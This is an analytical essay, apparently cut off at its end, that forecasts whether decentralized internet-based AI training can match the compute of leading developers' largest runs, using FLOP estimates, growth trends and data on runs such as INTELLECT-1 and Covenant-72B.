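# Forecasting whether decentralized training can gather frontier-level compute

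## What is being forecast, and in what units

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines that belong to many owners and exchange data over the ordinary internet. A few start-ups, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have trained language models this way. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs had used roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic behind the leading developers' biggest models. The forecast is about whether anyone can gather, from machines other people own, as much computing power as xAI, Google or OpenAI puts into a single model.

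### Training runs and who owns the machines

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds the model batches of text, split into word fragments called tokens. After each batch, software calculates how to change every parameter so that the model predicts the text slightly better, then makes those changes. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 of these updates. Nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition, which developers run on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

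One accelerator would take far too long, so developers divide each batch among thousands of them, and the chips must merge their corrections before the next batch begins. Training normally happens in one building because the short, direct cables there make this merging faster. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains that every extra connection between two chips adds a fixed delay, and that over long distances even the speed of light in fibre becomes a limit. Epoch AI calculates that merging after every batch over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Decentralized labs can make progress only because newer methods let the machines exchange far less data.

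Large developers have also started to split training runs across buildings, but their reason is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is hard to find in one place. A company can instead use multi-site training, which splits a run across several of its own data centres connected by dedicated fibre. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5.

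Writers use "decentralized" inconsistently. Kryś and colleagues call the company version "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for compute that a community provides. Transformer uses "decentralized" for the company version, and so does Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which describes a hypothetical run on a 10-gigawatt cluster. When a writer claims that decentralized training already works at the frontier, readers should check which kind the writer means.

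The difference matters for the forecast because a multi-site run is limited by what its developer can afford to build, while a decentralized run is limited by the pool of spare compute. That pool consists of accelerators that one training run could use and that are either idle or available to borrow or rent. GPT-4.5 is no evidence about the size of the pool, however many sites OpenAI used.

Kryś and colleagues also require that no central body coordinate the run. They grant that no training protocol has fully met this condition yet, so a forecast that used it would have no past runs to start from. Ownership and the type of connection are easier to check. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained with many contributors on different continents, meets both criteria.

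### Two formulas

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total that a model needs is its training compute, and for most language models two published figures are enough to estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, also written 6e22.

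The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters per token, only the active parameters count. The formula also ignores some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8e25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06e25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%, which is negligible next to a thousandfold gap.

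Nobody can count the tokens of a run that has not happened. To ask what a pool of machines could do, one has to start from the hardware:

compute gathered = machines × rated speed × utilization × time

Rated speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Utilization is the share of that speed used for useful training work. It always falls well short of 100%, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs; Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Both ranges describe ordinary training, where the chips sit close together. Slow connections between chips with different owners can only lower utilization.

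The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilization it delivers 3e14 FLOP/s. At that rate, INTELLECT-1's 6e22 FLOP would take one H100 about 2,300 days, or a hundred of them 23 days. xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5e26 FLOP, would take some 190,000 H100s 100 days at the same utilization.

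According to Erben and colleagues, the two formulas give results that differ by at most a factor of two when developers disclose enough to apply both to the same run. So a claim that one run was 50% larger than another means little unless both developers published their figures.

People also disagree about which operations belong in the total. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives both formulas for companies that must report under the EU's AI Act. In that annex, the Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate its own training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues lean towards leaving it out. The choice could become important because Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large future run to go into generating data rather than into the first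 pass over existing text.

### Precision, and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, so an H100 that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s with 16 bits runs at about 2e15 with 8 bits. The same chip's 32-bit and 8-bit speeds should therefore differ about fourfold. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained for a week on one GPU. Its developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits, and this alone makes the estimate of its training compute uncertain by a factor of four.

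Epoch AI and the European Commission both count every operation equally towards a training total, whatever its numerical precision. There is some justification for this, since Erben and colleagues find that a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits with the same number of FLOP. One can therefore compare totals of 6e22 and 5e26 FLOP without knowing how many bits each developer used, but comparing the speeds of two clusters requires knowing the precision at which each was measured.

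In December 2025, Epoch AI compared a frontier data centre, at 3e20 useful FLOP/s, with the largest active decentralized network it could find, at 9e17, and reported a gap of about 300 times. The data-centre figure assumes 8-bit training and 30% utilization. With 16-bit training, the same data centre would deliver half as many useful FLOP/s, and the gap would shrink to about 170 times. Either ratio can be used, but anyone who quotes one should say which precision it assumes.

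Analysts avoid part of the problem by counting in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one H100, about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of chip shipments, compares chips by their 8-bit speeds instead. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is usually similar at 16 bits, because chips' 8-bit and 16-bit speeds tend to scale together.

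Converting H100-equivalents back to FLOP/s can introduce errors. A million H100-equivalents amount to 1e21 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2e21 at 8 bits, so an analyst who uses one conversion for the leading developers and the other for the spare pool will put a factor-of-two error into the forecast without noticing. H100-equivalents also measure only theoretical speed, not memory or the connections between machines, which can matter more than the chip for pooled hardware.

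### Three meanings of "frontier-level"

A frontier run is a training run about as large as the largest of its time. But which time? Writers on decentralized training use "frontier-level" in at least three senses. Each one yields a question that evidence could settle, here with the end of 2030 as the deadline:

- **Same date.** Will a decentralized run finish by then with at least as much training compute as the largest run that any developer has completed up to that day?
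- **Fixed past date.** Will a decentralized run by then use at least 5e26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4?
- **Fixed threshold.** Will a decentralized run by then use more than 1e25 FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities?

The definition of frontier-level compute changes the forecast by years. Suppose decentralized runs start from 6e23 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest ones at the end of 2025, and keep growing twentyfold a year, its estimate of their past pace. They would cross 1e25 FLOP in about eleven months and pass Grok 4 in a little over two years. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute in frontier language models has itself grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Decentralized runs would need almost five years to catch a target that starts at 5e26 FLOP and grows at that rate. I use the twentyfold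 rate only to show how much the definition matters, not as a forecast, because it comes from a very small base.

A fixed threshold also falls further behind the frontier over time. The European Commission's lower threshold, 1e23 FLOP, is part of its test for what counts as a general-purpose model, and the largest decentralized runs have already passed it. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections in which hundreds of models could exceed 1e25 FLOP by 2026. A decentralized run of that size would matter to a regulator but would still be far behind the leaders.

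The same-date question is the main one, because it is the only one about whether pooled machines can match what the leading developers are using at the time. It is also the hardest to settle, because developers seldom report their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI puts the margin of error at about threefold either way for its most confident estimates and about thirtyfold for its speculative ones. If a decentralized run used half the estimated compute of the leading run, it would therefore be unclear whether it had matched the leading run.

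### From target to projection

The forecast requires a chain of estimates. The first is how much compute the largest training runs use and how fast that amount is growing. The second is how much compute decentralized runs have used, which is easier to measure because it can be calculated from a lab's published parameter and token counts. The third is supply, which covers the number of machines someone could hire or borrow and their rated speed, the first two terms of the hardware formula. Analysts then subtract losses from that supply. Some losses appear as lower utilization, but others do not, because machines that exchange less data may need more operations to produce an equally good model. The final step projects frontier compute and usable decentralized compute to the same date. An error in any estimate multiplies through to the forecast, and analysts have to guess most about supply.

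The result matters to regulators because rules based on training compute work best when few organisations can gather much of it. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres able to deliver what a frontier model needs. Regulators can watch a list that short, but it would not include a large enough pool of strangers' machines. The result also matters to developers of open models. Kryś and colleagues say the start-ups aim to gather enough community compute to build collectively owned, open-source models that rival the leading commercial products. That route would matter more if the companies that now release their models' parameters stopped doing so.

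## How much compute leading developers use, and how fast it grows

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still appears to be the largest training run with a published compute estimate. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 are limited.

Forecasters therefore have to infer the current target, either by extending the past growth of training runs beyond Grok 4 or by estimating how much compute the largest sites could deliver in a few months. Both methods are rough, but they give similar answers.

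### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI collected compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 and fitted exponential curves to them. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or is widely used. The growth rate depends on which models go into the fit:

| Models in the fit | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
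|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at time of release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5x | 3x to 10x |
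| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 5x | 4x to 6x |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7x | 5x to 10x |

The 9.5x figure is a poor guide to future growth. Language models started with little compute and grew quickly until they caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, and then their growth slowed to about 5x. The twentyfold growth of decentralized runs may be the same kind of catching up.

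The 4.2x figure has a weakness too, because it leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3x. Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x a year as a summary, which seems fair if readers keep in mind that some of the intervals are wide.

Extrapolating from GPT-3, which used about 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, supports that range. Growth of 4x a year gives 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 (estimated at 2e25), and 4e25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra (estimated at 5e25). Both models were already in the data, so the agreement is not very surprising. Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out more than a year after the data ends. Extrapolating to its release in July 2025 gives 3.5e26 FLOP at 4x a year and 1.1e27 at 5x. The estimate for Grok 4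 is 5e26, which is between the two but closer to the slower rate.

Extrapolating from Grok 4 at the same two rates puts the largest training run in October 2026 at roughly 3e27 to 4e27 FLOP. The record does not climb smoothly, though, because one very large run can hold it for a year or more.

### What one large site can deliver

Epoch AI put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, a frontier data centre, at 3e20 useful FLOP/s. A hundred days of 8-bit training at that speed would use 2.6e27 FLOP, about five times as much as Grok 4's training.

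The number of chips behind this speed is less certain. At 8 bits and 30% utilization, one H100-equivalent contributes about 6e14 useful FLOP/s, so 3e20 FLOP/s would require about 500,000 of them. But in the same December 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres, such as Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Five months later, Epoch AI estimated that this campus, which Amazon calls Project Rainier, had held around 500,000 at the end of 2025. The higher number is probably the better estimate for a top site at that date.

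Sites have grown since. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September, lists Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre in Memphis, as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If Colossus 2 has a similar ratio, it holds about 850,000 H100-equivalents and could produce a little over 4e27 FLOP in 100 days. xAI plans to expand the site to around 1.4 million.

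So a current target of around 3e27 FLOP is plausible on either method, and a single campus could now supply that much compute. This doesn't show that any developer has carried out such a run. xAI, for example, has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic rather than keep the whole campus for its own use.

### Why a fleet is larger than a run

OpenAI has published more about its total capacity than about any recent training run. The data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this corresponds to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's chip specifications and assumptions about which generations OpenAI had at each date. Power capacity tripled each year while computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

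The conversion assumes that OpenAI counted only the power its computing equipment draws. If it also counted cooling and other overheads, the estimates could be up to 30% too high. Epoch AI got a broadly similar figure for 2025 by dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill by plausible hourly GPU prices. This agreement makes it unlikely that the estimates are several times too high or too low, though Epoch AI calls them more tentative than its usual data.

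OpenAI's next training run won't use all 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The fleet also handles inference (answering users' requests) and runs the many smaller experiments that come before a large run, and its chips belong to several generations. Training one model on the whole fleet for 100 days, at 8 bits and 30% utilization, would use about 9e27 FLOP. The largest real run must be well below that, but outsiders don't know how far below.

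xAI gives a sense of the proportions. Its fleet at the end of 2025 came to perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the 190,000 or so that could complete a run the size of Grok 4 in 100 days. The comparison is loose, since xAI trained Grok 4 earlier in the year on a smaller fleet.

Epoch AI's estimates for the other leading developers are less precise. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's compute at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents. Google owned around five million, of which about half go to its cloud business and probably slightly less than half to its AI division, Google DeepMind. Meta owned about 2.3 million and uses many of them to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. The five companies' frontier AI work probably used less than half of the world's AI chips.

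Fleet size matters for the forecast because it limits how much compute a developer could put into a training run. If a fleet quadruples every year, the largest run can quadruple too without using a bigger share of the chips. Training compute could grow faster than the fleet for a while if competition pushed a developer to give one run a bigger share, or more slowly if paying customers took most of the new capacity.

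Developers' plans point to more growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its spending in 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its electrical power would have grown 2.5x a year, somewhat below the recent 3x. Its computing power would grow faster than that because of better chips.

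### What could slow the growth

Longer runs have been one source of growth, and they can't lengthen forever. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by about 1.4x a year. It also estimated the length beyond which a longer run stops paying. A developer that must finish by a given date gets more training time if it starts earlier, but it then has to begin with older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and that chips deliver 1.35x more performance per dollar each year. Together these make a given outlay on training worth about 4.05 times as much after a one-year wait. A run that lasts L years therefore gives

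value of the run ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.715 years. That comes to 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate, and its confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On past trends, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029. Some developers may already be there.

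If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, 5x annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6x, and 4x growth to about 2.9x. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

Moving data also makes larger training runs less efficient. A larger model generally needs more updates, so each update must be faster for the run to finish on time. Developers speed up an update by dividing it among more chips, but each chip then does less arithmetic relative to the data it must fetch from its own memory and from other chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this seriously slows three-month runs beyond about 2e28 FLOP. Developers could train larger models than that, but their chips would spend more and more time waiting for data.

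At about 2e31 FLOP comes what Epoch AI calls the latency wall, the point where even an unlimited number of chips would not help. The calculation assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters and B tokens per batch needs 20N/B updates. Each update passes through every layer of the model forward and then backward, with two exchanges between chips per layer each way. Those exchanges have to happen one after another, so the model can have at most

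N = (training time × B) / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

A model with 120 layers, trained for three months on batches of 4 million tokens with a delay of 9 microseconds, would have about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to 2e31 FLOP.

Neither number is fixed, because both depend on batch size. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens add little. Nobody outside the leading labs knows exactly where that point lies for very large models. When Epoch AI used a more favourable published relation between batch size and training data, the start of the slowdown moved from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP. Its later design for a 10-gigawatt cluster assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens and a training run of 5e28 FLOP, which is above the lower limit of 2e28.

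When the largest known training run was 5e25 FLOP, Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2e28 FLOP in around three years. That is a 400-fold increase, which would take closer to four years at 4x to 5x a year. Starting from Grok 4, the same growth rates would reach 2e28 FLOP between late 2027 and early 2028. I would treat 2e28 FLOP more as the point where scaling gets harder than as a ceiling.

Power is a more immediate difficulty, at least in any one place. Epoch AI looked at American gas power plants, and the most unused capacity it found at any one was about 800 megawatts. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Some companies generate their own electricity while they wait, but when Epoch AI wrote, it knew of no planned AI data centre that would get more than a gigawatt this way. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that the country as a whole has 76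 gigawatts of spare power, provided that data centres cut their demand for about 22 hours a year when the grid is busiest. A developer that can train across several sites can use some of that power.

Money may be the firmer limit. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Those companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Anthropic and OpenAI can grow faster than that for now by taking over chips that others use today. If the two had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five.

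After that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry makes chips. For compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Compute would still grow if spending slowed, because even flat spending adds chips and newer chips are faster.

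Safety decisions can also delay runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes holding back the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

These limits make it risky to extend the trend to 2030. At 4x a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 1e30 FLOP. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster would deliver 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.4e29 in nine months. Reaching 1e30 would take about seven times as much compute as the nine-month run, through faster chips, better utilization or more power. That is possible, but growth closer to 3x a year seems at least as likely by the end of the decade, and the target could then be several times smaller than the trend implies.

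### Leading developers can spread out too

Limits on single sites may not favour decentralized training, even though its machines are spread out from the start. Leading developers can also spread training across multiple sites, with much better connections between them.

Meta now routinely trains single models across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and, since Llama 4, has run single training jobs on 100,000 GPUs across several. Different buildings work on different parts of each batch. They can exchange most of their corrections to the model while the chips are still calculating, so somewhat slower links do little harm. Chips that need to communicate more often stay close together, and only 11.3% of network traffic passes between buildings.

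Meta now wants to train models that need millions of GPUs. Li and colleagues expect power and grid limits to split those runs across regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. They built a test network with up to 500 kilometres of coiled fibre to find out which ways of dividing the work suit such distances. Google's new Virgo network is also for AI workloads that exceed the space and power of individual data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

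Distance alone seems to lower GPU utilization only slightly when the link between sites is good. NVIDIA ran training for a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Utilization was 49%, compared with 51% when all the GPUs were in Chicago. The two sites together still had far fewer GPUs than a frontier run uses.

Epoch AI analysed a much larger hypothetical case, a 10-gigawatt cluster spread across the eastern United States. Its data centres would sit next to 23 power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would link them. The cluster would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, that takes about 1.8 million updates, so each must finish in about 4.8 seconds for the run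 to last 100 days.

Epoch AI allowed 0.25 seconds per update for synchronization, which brings the sites' copies of the model back into agreement. The main obstacle is the amount of data rather than distance, since light travels the length of the fibre in 0.024 seconds. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. In the worst case, synchronization would add five days to the run.

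Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, mostly for practical reasons. More sites mean more permits, more things that can break and more complicated software. A single campus also lets a developer adopt future training methods that need more communication. The design mainly shows that a shortage of power in one place would not hold back frontier training for long.

All of these arrangements merge corrections after every batch, which is why they need such fast links. Decentralized labs instead use low-communication methods, in which machines work on their own for many batches and then exchange a summary of what has changed. Google DeepMind developed the best known of these, DiLoCo, and has continued to work on it. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, speeds that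 it considers achievable with existing internet connections between data centres.

The method it used divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how each group trains its own copy of the model and regularly sends pieces of it to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back. If a chip fails, only its own group stops. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that can continue without failed chips.

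The failures and the million chips were simulated, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. Models with up to 9 billion parameters matched conventionally trained ones on standard tests. The formula for training compute gives only about 8e21 FLOP for the run with 9 billion parameters and about 3e22 for a smaller model trained on more text, which is half as much as INTELLECT-1 used. So these results don't establish that low-communication training works at the frontier. Meta avoids such methods. Li and colleagues consider only techniques that leave the training calculation unchanged, because anything else could make things harder for the teams who tune and debug the models.

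But if low-communication training works at a larger scale, the leading developers could use it too, and they would start with far more chips. They could also use it to train on their own idle chips. In another experiment, Douillard and colleagues simulated extra chips becoming available for part of a run, as they might at night when fewer people use a company's products. With up to four times the usual number of groups, training took 62% as long as it did without the extra chips, while conventional training with the same extra chips took 80%. Google could therefore use some of the idle chips that a decentralized project might otherwise hope to borrow.

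## What decentralized training runs have reached so far

Covenant-72B, which finished training in early 2026, is the largest decentralized run with published figures, at about 4.8e23 FLOP. That is roughly the compute one leading developer used almost six years earlier, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with around 3e23 FLOP in 2020. Grok 4's estimated compute is about 1,000 times that of Covenant-72B, and a frontier run in October 2026 will probably use about 6,000 times as much.

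The table covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes and token counts of the first three runs, and the formula 6 × parameters × tokens converts these to FLOP. For Pluralis-8B, *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured total, slightly above the 2.6e22 FLOP that the formula gives. Orion-100B used far less compute than the other runs, although its model has the most parameters.

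| Run | When | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Peers | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10B | 1T | 6e22 | up to 14, with 112 H100s | approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9e23 | unclear | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to early 2026 | 72B | about 1.1T | 4.8e23 | 16.9 on average, at most 20 | anyone with eight B200s or equivalent |
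| Pluralis-8B | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | 8.6B | 500B | 3.1e22 | about 60 contributors at a time, 330 in all | anyone with a suitable consumer GPU |
| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100B | 1.1B | 6.6e20 | 48 single GPUs | nobody, as the developer rented the GPUs |

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs up to December 2025 used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. The upper end looks high, because training Consilience 40B, the largest model on its list, had used about half that after 1.2 trillion tokens.

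The table omits Prime Intellect's two later models for different reasons. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes, but they only helped fine-tune an existing 32-billion-parameter model. INTELLECT-3 was a larger fine-tuning run, and Prime Intellect did it on centralized hardware.

### Why the biggest model is not the biggest run

Training compute depends on both parameters and tokens, so a model can have a record number of parameters without much training. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, announced in March 2026 that it had trained "the largest decentralized AI model on record". The model, DiLoCoX-107B, has 107 billion parameters, 48% more than Covenant-72B, and 0G Labs dated it eight months earlier.

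In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) of China Mobile and 0G trained a 107-billion-parameter model over connections of 1 gigabit per second. Ordinary training over the same connections was 357 times slower. They split the model across many GPUs because the original DiLoCo needs every GPU to hold a full copy, which is impossible at this size.

But they trained the model very little. 0G's own account, *DiLoCoX*, describes 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with roughly 100 million tokens, and calls the run a proof of concept. The run also only simulated internet connections, using software to slow the links between 20 servers.

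0G doesn't give the total number of tokens. One pass through WikiText-103 would take about 6.6e19 FLOP, so even a hundred passes would use only a ninth of INTELLECT-1's compute. At its speed of 3,728 tokens per second, the system would need more than nine years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B was trained on.

Orion-100B did use real internet connections. Macrocosmos, a company that develops training software, rented 48 A100 GPUs in five American data centres and gave each one a slice of the model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest pretraining run over the open internet that the company knows of. The run stopped after about two days because of the cost. By then the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, and the run had used about a ninetieth of INTELLECT-1's compute.

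Cruz describes the run as a test of whether the system works. It is a useful test because it shows that GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each can train a model far too large for any one of them. Parameter count is a fair measure of that kind of progress, but it can misstate how much compute anyone has gathered by a factor of hundreds.

### Who trained Covenant-72B

Covenant AI ran the project on Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into "subnets", each of which pays participants in tokens for a particular kind of work. Covenant AI's training platform, Templar, was Subnet 3. Anyone could join without approval, but the model card, *Covenant-72B*, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia B200 chips or equivalent, which means a data-centre server that very few individuals own.

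In each round, every peer trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then uploaded a compressed summary of the changes. One participant, the validator, scored the uploads and chose at most 20 to merge into the model. On average, 24.4 peers uploaded changes each round, and 16.9 of those uploads were merged.

So nearly a third of the active peers contributed nothing in a typical round. Lidin and colleagues explain that the validator rejected some uploads because they failed its checks or seemed poor, and that they kept a few more peers active than they needed, to replace any that dropped out. Still, rounds usually had more than 20 candidates but fewer than 20 acceptable uploads.

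At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. The true number may be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain accounts, which can change hands. The average round combined the work of about 135 B200s, which is a better measure of the network's size at any one time than the 70 contributors reported in headlines. A B200 has about 2.25 times the rated 16-bit speed of an H100, so this was roughly 300 H100-equivalents, when the largest single sites had several hundred thousand.

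Low participation also forced Covenant AI to change its learning rate schedule. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually reduce it on a schedule that matches the amount of text they intend to use. Covenant AI had too few peers to reach its token target on the original schedule, so at around step 80,000 it held the rate level for 13,500 steps before reducing it again.

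The run began on 12 September 2025 with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*. The final report gives about 1.1 trillion, while TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* gives roughly 1.2 trillion. No exact count exists because peers send only their changes to the model. The organisers instead estimate tokens from the number of active peers and the expected work per round, with a correction for failed uploads. A difference of 100 billion tokens would change the compute total by only 9%.

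### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B, the two earlier decentralized models and two similarly sized models that other groups trained in ordinary data centres. One test, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
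|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6e22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9e23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 (data centre) | 5.5e23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (data centre) | 8.4e23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, with a little over half the compute. Supporters of decentralized training usually quote this comparison, but LLaMA-2-70B did better on five of the seven tests. It also wasn't a frontier model even when Meta released it in July 2023, since GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was trained with more than 20 times as much compute.

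The lead on MMLU may have little to do with how the machines were connected. Covenant AI trained on newer, better-filtered web text and finished with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. That final stage raised scores on some harder tests and slightly lowered them on some easier ones. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences to data and training recipes, and acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

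K2 is probably the better comparison because it used a very similar amount of compute. The two base models perform about equally well. After further training as chatbots, Covenant's version scored clearly lower than K2's on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0), but higher on following instructions. I think this is good evidence that a decentralized run can produce a model as good as is normal for its compute, at least with a couple of dozen well-equipped peers.

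Consilience 40B used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, and its MMLU result was no better than guessing. Nous Research hadn't finished training it, which may explain part of the gap. The compute total in the first table counts all the arithmetic a project did, including any that was wasted.

### How fast the network ran

We can calculate Covenant-72B's training speed from its published settings. Each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, with 30 steps in a round. A round took about 1,270 seconds, including 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds to exchange changes to the model.

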